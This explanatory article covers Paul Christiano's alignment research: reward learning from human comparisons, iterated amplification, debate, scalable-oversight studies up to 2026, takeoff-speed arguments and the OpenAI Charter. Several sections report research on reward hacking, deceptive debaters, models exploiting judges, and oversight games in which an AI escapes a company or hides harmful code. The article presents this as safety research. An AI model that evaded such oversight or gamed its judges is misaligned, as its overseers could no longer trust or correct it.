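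In an August 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, published as *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve the alignment problem on paper in advance. He took MIRI's figure to be close to zero. He doubted that a few failed attempts showed a problem to be very hard, because in his experience such problems often gave way after ten years of effort. He described prosaic AI as "about as bad as things would have gotten" for alignment. In the 2021 question session he put the chance of finding an algorithm that looks on paper as if it should work at "50-50", and said that most people around him were more doubtful. The two estimates are too loose to show a trend, since he had warned in the 2019 interview that his numbers were made up and would change if someone asked again.

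MIRI meanwhile looked for an alternative to gradient descent. Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, described a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", designed from the start to be transparent and alignable. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later explained that the institute had expected this to fail but thought the possible gain made it worth trying. Christiano used the same kind of reasoning to support work on the opposite case, in which AI is built by known methods.

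### The 10% estimate after large language models

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning. These systems fit Christiano's definition fairly well. The transformer, their network design, dates from 2017 and could strictly be called a new idea, but it is a way of arranging a network and explains little about how intelligence works. Christiano's expectations about training match these systems less closely, since much of their ability came from predicting text.

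The success of language models should raise anyone's estimate of the chance that known methods are enough for AGI. How much depends on how surprising that success would have been if AGI required a new idea. Someone who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and thought this success ten times as likely if known methods are enough would now have odds of 10 to 9, or about 53%. Someone who thought it only three times as likely, perhaps because language models could have come this far and still lacked something essential, would be at 25%. Christiano's figure was a lower bound, so this success does not contradict it, but it does make his conclusion depend much less on the guess that early work is ten times as valuable. At 53%, the prosaic case outweighs all others combined even if an hour of work is worth the same whenever AGI arrives.

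The same evidence is much less useful for judging whether people can align these systems. Bensinger agreed that MIRI had bet against deep learning and lost, but said its researchers were as pessimistic as ever about aligning deep networks.

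## Iterated amplification: supervising stronger systems in small steps

Christiano's 2016 essay left open how anyone could calculate a reward for what people want. A year later, he and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind partly solved this by having people compare examples of behaviour and training a neural network to predict their choices. This works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad. For tasks where they can't, Christiano proposed iterated amplification, in which a person supervises each new model with the help of copies of the previous model.

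### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used two neural networks. One controlled a simulated robot or played a video game. The other, the reward model, estimated how good each moment of the behaviour was. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. If the reward model gives the clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, its predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

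e^*R*₁ / (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to fit the choices people have made so far. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning trains the first network to earn as much predicted reward as possible.

The researchers had no obvious formula for a good backflip, but they taught a simulated robot to do backflips this way with 900 comparisons, which took them less than an hour. On a set of standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the agent the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agent learned most of them to some degree but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

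The team had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the agent moved on to behaviour that the reward model had not been trained on, and the results could be bizarre. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. OpenAI later used the same basic method on language models in InstructGPT (2022).

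*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used the phrase "beyond human scale" for tasks that are too complex for people to judge directly. Most people can recognise a backflip, for example, but very few can tell whether a large computer network is secure. One alternative to direct judgement is to wait for the outcome, but it takes about ten years to learn whether a new transit system was a good idea. Another is to reward something easier to measure, such as user satisfaction, but this can lead to reward hacking.

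### The amplification loop

Amplification breaks a hard question into parts that a model can already handle:

1. A person takes a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers the smaller question. The person asks several more, then combines the replies into a full answer.
3. Training adjusts the model to give the full answer directly, without the smaller questions.
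4. The person repeats the process with copies of the improved model, which makes harder questions manageable.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) to mean a person answering questions with access to a model *M*. Each round trains a new model to imitate the person working with the previous model, so *M*₁ imitates Amp(*M*₀), *M*₂ imitates Amp(*M*₁), and so on. To save human time, Christiano and his co-authors also trained a second model to copy how the person splits questions and combines answers. If everything goes well, the final model behaves like an enormous team of people. If each question is split into five smaller ones, ten levels of splitting produce nearly ten million questions at the lowest level.

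Suppose a city has to choose between a tram line and bus lanes. (The 2018 paper uses a similar example, but these figures are invented.) The first model can only look up single facts in the plans. In round one, a person who wants to know the cost of the tram line asks the model for the line's length (12 kilometres), the price per kilometre of track ($30 million) and the price of the trams ($60 million), then calculates a total of $420 million. From many answers like this one, the model learns to estimate the cost of a project in one step.

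In round two, the person asks which project the city should choose. Copies of the improved model reply that the tram line would cost $420 million and carry 9,000 passengers an hour, while the bus lanes would cost $90 million and carry 2,000. The person decides that the extra capacity is worth the money and recommends the tram. The next model learns to make such recommendations itself, and its designers hope it also learns the value judgements behind them. But the person in round two never saw the length of the line. If it is really 21 kilometres, the tram would cost $690 million, and the recommendation may be wrong because nobody in this round checked the length.

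### Tests on toy problems

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing problems, using a short program in place of the person to split the questions. In one problem, a table linked each of 64 items to another, and the model had to work out where an item would end up after as many as 63 jumps. The program split the question of where 32 jumps lead into two smaller ones, first where 16 jumps lead and then where another 16 lead from there. The other problems included finding the shortest route through a network and evaluating a long chain of definitions.

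For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown, using about twice the computation per question. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification called the splitting program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the problem. This difference is encouraging if the program stands for an expensive human expert.

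The model was always a little less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below, because each correct answer required several correct answers to easier problems. Training moved to larger problems only once the model matched at least 85% of the team's answers.

The researchers acknowledged that these tests did not show whether people can split real problems. The program always split the questions sensibly, and the researchers could check every answer. The models also had no incentive to deceive anyone. In 2025, *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* still described having people split problems as hard to scale to complex tasks, and proposed training an AI to split them instead.

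### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards whichever one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, based the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They also showed how a short debate could settle a question too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below a billion and gives a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent points to it. After about thirty halvings, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

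In their experiment, the judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image of a handwritten digit. The debaters saw the whole image. Each had to name a digit at the start, one honestly and one falsely, and they then took turns revealing pixels.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |

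When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, accuracy after debate was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but not lie about them, so the game was much easier to judge than an argument in words.

In theory, the debaters can be far more capable than the judge, as long as the judge can follow the last step of the argument. Debate therefore depends less than amplification on a small gap in ability between supervisor and system, and more on well-matched debaters and a competent judge. DeepMind's recursive reward modeling, also from 2018, is closer to amplification because it trains AI assistants to help people evaluate the next system.

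### Small steps and accumulating faults

Amplification needs each model to be only a little stronger than the one before, because the earlier model has to help supervise its successor. Christiano and colleagues expected the team to be "modestly smarter" than the model at every point in training. If a new model were much smarter than the team, the team could no longer tell whether its answers were good. A gap that large is unlikely while the model only copies the team's answers, but more likely if the model learns by reinforcement to earn the team's approval, which the researchers suspected many important applications would require.

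Faults must also not build up from round to round. Suppose, for illustration, that each round preserves 99% of what the designers intended, and that later rounds neither repair nor worsen earlier losses. After 20 rounds, about 82% (0.99²⁰) is left, but at 95% a round, only about 36% is left. Real losses could be smaller, because a later team might notice and correct some mistakes. A program that improves at Go by playing itself also learns from its own earlier versions, but the rules of the game determine who won. Amplification has no such external check and relies only on the judgement of the person and the models helping.

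Smaller steps are safer individually, but there are more of them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, worked out the best compromise for a chain in which each model, once trusted, oversees the next. They used Elo ratings, the chess system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten times for every loss. If the overseer has a rating of *G* at the oversight task and the system it oversees has a rating of *H*, the chance that one step succeeds is

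1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The whole chain succeeds only if every step does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the final system is 800 points more intelligent than the first overseer, and that overseeing is easy enough to give an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally intelligent opponent. Suppose also that each point of intelligence adds one point of skill for both the overseer and its opponent.

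| Number of steps | Intelligence gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps work better than one or eight. Engels and colleagues also estimated success rates for four games played by language models, using the best number of steps and a total intelligence gap of 400 points. The rate was 9.4% in a game where an AI tries to escape from a company, 10.0% in one where it hides harmful code, and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. The games are simple, and the models were only playing hostile roles. Errors in a real chain may also depend on one another, which could make the results better or worse.

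### Steps in training and steps in the world

The steps in amplification are rounds of training, which a laboratory controls. It can train for a shorter time, test the result, and go back to an earlier version. It can't control progress in the rest of the world, but if someone published a much better learning algorithm, the laboratory could still use it to train a weak model first, then a slightly stronger one. Christiano made this point in the discussion under Yudkowsky (2018), *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, writing that before people have an extremely intelligent AI, they "have (or could choose to train)" a less intelligent one.

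So amplification depends on the laboratory being able to make intermediate models and having time to use them, rather than on the usual forecast that AI progress will be gradual.

The first condition could fail even in a careful laboratory, because engineers control how much training they add but not how much ability it produces. For example, 10% more training could suddenly make a model good at deceiving its overseers. Amplification therefore assumes that capability grows gradually within a training run. The 2018 experiments could not test this assumption for the abilities that matter most.

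The time available for amplification depends on the pace of AI progress and on competitors. In a 2021 interview with AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano guessed that one to five years would separate AI that doubles human productivity from AI that makes human labour basically obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that the gap would be only a month. Twenty rounds of two weeks each would take forty weeks, which fits into Christiano's estimate but not into the one he attributed to Yudkowsky. A competitor could also skip the supervision and build the stronger system first. Christiano thought that a safety method that made development even ten times slower was almost certainly doomed.

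### Yudkowsky's challenge and Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky published his criticism in 2018 with Christiano's replies inserted, and Yudkowsky extended it in a later comment, which Christiano also answered. Their main points were:

| Yudkowsky's objection | Christiano's reply |
|---|---|
| A system of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. People who each see a small piece of a computation can carry out something that none of them understands. | Misalignment comes from particular pressures in training. The plan is to build weak agents without them, combine the agents without adding any, and repeat. |
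| Only an exact imitation of a person is sure to share that person's good qualities, and an AI able to produce one would already be dangerously powerful. | Exact imitation is implausible, and the plan doesn't need it. A smarter overseer that can see into a weaker model's reasoning should be able to catch harmful actions. |
| Training leaves "weird squiggles" in what a model learns, which are faults that show up on unusual inputs. A faulty first model can't be trusted to build the next. | Developers can keep retraining on the unusual inputs that the system meets. Only failures that nobody could recover from have to be ruled out, and a model can keep well away from those. |
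| A person with an IQ of 100 could not build a well-aligned person with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years. Going through many small steps doesn't help someone who can't do the job directly. | The gap need not be large. Even if amplification fails, the overseer can be nearly as intelligent as the system in training. |

Yudkowsky also proposed a test case in which each agent knows arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and stops running at the end of that day. He asked how a large number of these agents could invent an advanced, calculus-based method for training neural networks. He suspected that they could do it only by blindly following steps, like clerks working through a program, and that their good intentions would then have no influence on what the program did.

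Christiano agreed that aligned agents could jointly carry out a misaligned computation. He thought the disagreement was about how far intellectual work can be broken into pieces. He suggested finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment. The 2018 toy problems don't settle this, because the researchers chose problems they knew how to split.

Small steps answer the fourth objection better than the third. They can carry good behaviour from one model to the next, but they can't create it in the first model. Retraining fixes ordinary mistakes, but Christiano pointed out that it is harder to deal with a model whose first serious failure is to dismantle the process meant to correct it. He also said that amplification needed two further techniques, one for seeing into a model's reasoning and one for preventing rare disasters. Christiano said he would be "largely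 convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could show that either was impossible.

Later language models weaken the second objection somewhat, because they became good at imitating human writing well before anyone built a superintelligence. But Yudkowsky was asking for more than imitation that fools a human reader, since such a copy could still have harmful properties that no reader would notice.

### Scalable oversight in 2025 and 2026

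Much of the recent experimental work is on debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, but did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. The gain is modest, since guessing would give 50%, but the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

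The results were mixed with AI judges. In one version of the test, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. This also matters for amplification, because AI will have to do most of the judging in any long chain of supervision.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for some of the mixed results. They had a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings, and a single critique worked about as well as a full debate. In the three pairings where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge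 did much less of its own checking when given a critique. With only five pairings, this pattern is only plausible, but it suggests that a gap in ability between critic and judge can be useful.

Many methods that split questions face a more basic difficulty. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even when the opponent knows it must exist. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes having the opponent assign a probability to each subclaim instead of locating the error. An honest opponent can then defeat a false argument, but the method is useful for establishing true ones only under an extra condition, which the paper calls stability.

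Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues have one model propose a solution, a second criticise it, the first reply, and a judge decide. They describe this work as the first evidence that training with debate produces less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's scores. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training improved mathematical accuracy but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

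The 2026 review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls it premature to rank oversight methods for working AI agents. Another review, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, warns that debate and similar techniques might not scale to superhuman systems.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. They argued that AI would produce more work than human supervisors could review long before the work became too difficult for experts to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who said there was no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model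 to read the first one's output. Christiano's 2018 proposal also included one model checking another, but a person still chose the questions and decided how to combine the answers.

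## The argument that progress would be gradual, 2018

Iterated amplification works only if developers have intermediate models and time to use them. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave a reason to expect both, arguing that somebody would build slightly weaker AI before anyone built the most powerful kind. Christiano was a researcher at OpenAI that year and discussed the same ideas in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. But he published the essay on his personal blog, The Sideways View, as his own opinion.

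### What counts as slow

By Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval (average growth of about 19% a year) before the first one-year doubling (100%). He expected the same pattern at lower speeds, with an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41%). If output grew by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years, it would more than double, and the takeoff would be slow even if output doubled again the year after. If growth stayed at 3% until the year it reached 100%, the takeoff would be fast. Most takeoffs that are slow by this definition would be "moderate" in Bostrom's terms.

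AI Impacts looked for exceptions to this pattern in estimates of past world output. It found only two periods in which output seems to have doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, less certain, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the industrial revolution was slow in this sense.

A slow takeoff can still feel abrupt to people living through it. The LessWrong discussion *a slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple model in which AI does the same work as people and its output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the last years look like this:

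| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output very nearly doubles over the first four years, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling, so this takeoff just qualifies as slow. Yet AI goes from doing a ninth as much work as people in year 2 to three times as much in year 5.

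World output is also a late indicator, because companies need time to reorganise around a new technology. A laboratory could have a dangerous system before economic growth changed at all. Yudkowsky expected roughly that in a 2021 debate with Christiano.

### Why a worse version should come first

Christiano's main argument was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so if many people are trying to build useful AI, one of them will build the worse version first. He also argued that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He guessed that AI able to raise world growth to 50% a year would come before AI able to raise it to 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades.

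Christiano thought people who expected a fast takeoff disagreed with him mainly about the period before AGI. They pictured a world much like that of 2018 in which one project suddenly gained a decisive advantage, while he pictured a world that weaker AI had already transformed. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that a new human-level AI could not go online and take over every computer, because much dumber AIs would already have taken over the easy ones.

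The argument gives the order of events but not the time between them. A worse version might precede a better one by ten years or ten days, depending on how fast developers improve it, and Christiano's "years" was a judgement rather than a deduction. The argument also depends on people outside the leading project seeing the worse version or building their own. A laboratory that was well ahead and used its intermediate systems only in-house could go through every step in order while everyone else saw a jump.

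The best counterargument Christiano knew was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had used in 2013. If an AI slightly worse than AGI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the next improvement would have enormous effects. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for immediate reproductive success, not for the ability to do science or build civilisations. Engineers, however, would work to make a chimpanzee-level AI useful. He thought the result would be nothing like a chimpanzee, and could almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018.

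This reply is good but incomplete. Later language models gained many useful abilities as a side effect of learning to predict text. But their developers also tested each version and trained it further on useful tasks, which natural selection could not do.

Christiano conceded that nuclear weapons were the biggest exception to an otherwise great historical record of gradual progress. But there were strong reasons to expect a jump in that case. He said that arguments anywhere near as strong would have persuaded him to expect one in AI, but he had not found any.

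Another argument for a sudden jump was that AGI might depend on a "secret sauce" without which a system stays nearly useless. Christiano asked why anyone should expect this. The transformer may be the closest thing to such an ingredient so far, and the first GPT model built on it, in 2018, was weak. Christiano answered several other arguments by saying that a weaker version would come first. Before an AI could improve itself quickly, a slightly worse AI would already be doing so more slowly, and someone would have trained a smaller model before anyone got a sudden gain from scaling one up.

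These answers all repeat the main argument, so they are no stronger than its assumption that a slightly worse system is only slightly less useful. Christiano wrote that he did not yet understand the core intuitions for fast takeoff and suspected that they were missing from the list of arguments he had answered.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined how often technology advances abruptly. It gathered 21 case studies covering 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the time needed to send a message across the Atlantic. Discover reported that the researchers offered between $50 and $500 for good examples of abrupt change.

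They measured each jump by extending the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and counting how many years of progress at the old rate it equaled. They called a jump of ten to a hundred years a moderate discontinuity and one of a hundred or more a large one. A discontinuity was robust if it clearly departed from the past trend. Many did not, because the earlier data were too erratic.

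*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress, from 63 events. Only ten of those events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor.

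The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. Explosives went from about half as effective as TNT to twice as effective over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. The bomb equaled about 5,600 years of progress if explosives had been improving exponentially, doubling every 500 years, and about three million years if they had been improving linearly. That jump is enormous by either measure, but the case of the ship Great Eastern is less clear. It was some 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend for warships, which had been growing along an even steeper curve.

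The choice of measure matters just as much. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was a huge advance for a short message, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Some of the jumps grew out of steady progress on something else. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but none could set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919, as soon as they had that range, a plane crossed roughly four times as fast as the ocean liner that held the record. Grace thought an observer could have predicted the missile's jump by comparing the trends for rockets and planes. In other cases the jump began a period of faster progress. The first superconductor in a new family of materials was barely above the trend, but a year later a second one worked at over 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

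AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its results don't estimate the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. The true rate is probably lower than in this sample, where 18 of the 38 trends still had no discontinuity of ten years or more. This supports Christiano's claim that large jumps are unusual, but it gives little help in deciding whether AI will be an exception. Grace noted four features of nuclear weapons that might explain their jump: a newly discovered physical phenomenon, a sharp rise in spending, late recognition that they were possible, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. AI development has also had a sharp rise in spending. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in 2008 about whether AI that does AI research has a critical mass of its own.

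### Changes of pace since 2024

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but it doesn't directly measure what they can do. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that growth in the best score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Growth in the time horizon accelerated by 40% in October 2024.

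The scores behind the index show roughly where the change came. Each of these models held the record when it came out:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. The record score rose by 10 points in the seven months before o1's release. A rise that large would have taken about nineteen months at the average rate from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Individual scores are noisy, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a more careful analysis comparing eight kinds of curve. On three of four measures, the best fit was one line for older models and another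 for reasoning models, with a jump between them. The second line was two to three times as steep.

Those three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

Nineteen months of progress is far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years for even a moderate discontinuity. But that threshold is better suited to older technologies, such as pyramids, than to AI. Ten years before o1, there were no GPT models, so AI could jump by several years' progress and leave everyone unprepared without appearing on a list like Grace's. Another possible discontinuity came in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to an analysis titled *over eight months of progress in two*, the model was more than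 eight months of progress ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which came two months earlier. Converted into a time horizon, this would be a rise from about 12 hours to 87, though that figure is extrapolated from index scores and was not measured in a test.

The most detailed study of the recent pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures. METR estimated that progress since October 2025, measured on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, had been 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding nineteen months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9,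 and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of it.

Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it did so here on the grounds that publishing the evidence could speed up other developers. METR disclosed this and added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

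In November 2026, a blogger who had seen only the public scores argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running page of comments, that each laboratory had sped up once. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. If AI assistance had set off a second acceleration of the whole field, the leading edge should now be moving at about four times its original pace, and it isn't. Anthropic may have sped up later simply because it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

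METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this reading, and METR thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. However, Anthropic had a model that reasoned before answering by February 2025, eight months before its pace changed, so on this reading the change must have come from the scale of the training rather than its first use. Future scores should help to decide, because Anthropic's progress should continue at the new rate if it made a one-time change of method, but should keep accelerating as AI assistants improve if their help is the main cause.

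The public data also cannot clearly distinguish a jump from a change of slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, granted that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but thought the internal models ruled this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the points well.

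### Jumps, slopes and the time to react

A change of slope is compatible with the gradualness claim as long as no system lands far above its predecessors. Developers still get a model at every level on the way up, and can test a safety method on each. A jump removes some of those models. Both leave less time, however. If the scores reach a warning sign at some distance below a dangerous level, the time left is

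(distance − jump) / rate of progress

If the distance is 30 points and the rate is 15 points a year, developers have two years. They have one year if the rate doubles or if there is a jump of 15 points at the old rate, and six months if both happen. A safety team that needs eighteen months to develop and test a new safeguard would finish in time only in the first case, although a faster rate without a jump would give it intermediate models to test.

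People also tend to notice a change of slope late, because a few high scores may be noise. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive of their forecasting models. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

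Developers have the same difficulty with their own warning signs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The tests are also becoming less informative as models approach full marks. METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), notes in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

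## The OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing, 2018

In April 2018, while Christiano was arguing on his own blog that AI progress would be gradual, his employer OpenAI published a statement of principles called the Charter. In it, the company promised that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help the rival. The promise can only work if people can tell in advance that AGI is close, though it includes no forecast of how fast AI will improve.

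### What the founders wrote about takeoff

OpenAI's founders were discussing races and takeoff before the company existed. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. He linked to a blog post titled "Should AI Be Open?". Some copies of the thread hide his name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) includes it. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied.

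Sutskever explained that the post was about a hard takeoff. If one happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open publication would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from the finished technology, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything in the meantime was good for recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". During its later dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) quoted the remarks on openness to show that he had accepted this plan.

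Sutskever thought a hard takeoff was possible but gave no probability for it. His plan has a weakness in that case, because a laboratory can only become more secretive in time if it knows it is getting close.

In another message, from February 2016, Sutskever wrote that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". By July 2017 he thought neural networks had been right all along and had mainly needed better hardware, though several key ideas were still missing. He expected hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would be a ten-thousandfold gain in four. After that, he wrote, someone who ran an experiment overnight with the right algorithm might have "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". This forecast fits the resemblance claim, because it relies on familiar methods, but not the gradualness claim, because AGI could arrive suddenly. He also expected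 robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which was far too early.

Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had described a different future in a March 2016 draft answer for Wired. He suggested that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. That only works if no agent gets far ahead of the others, so it is hard to reconcile with an AGI that appears overnight.

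By January 2018 the founders were worried about losing. Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied the same day with a plan for expansion, and added that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He wrote that OpenAI should make clear that it would not destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He listed this under keeping the moral high ground, which he called the company's biggest tool. A company that expects to lose also gives up less by promising to help the winner.

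### What the Charter promises

Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter on 2 April 2018, and Musk answered within an hour that it sounded fine. In the draft, AGI had to outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work. OpenAI dropped "creative" from the published version, which probably made the definition harder to meet, because a system now had to outperform humans at most routine work too.

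In the Charter's assist clause, OpenAI worries that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

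The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because OpenAI thought advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. In the same passage, OpenAI says it believes AI will have broad effects on society before AGI arrives. The Charter gives no argument for this belief, though Christiano had just argued for something similar at length.

OpenAI appointed nobody to decide whether a rival was value-aligned, so OpenAI itself would presumably decide. Its founders already distrusted DeepMind, the obvious candidate. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they feared it too. If DeepMind had taken a clear lead in 2018, they could have decided that it did not qualify and that OpenAI should race harder. The clause therefore offers least protection against a race between laboratories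 that distrust each other.

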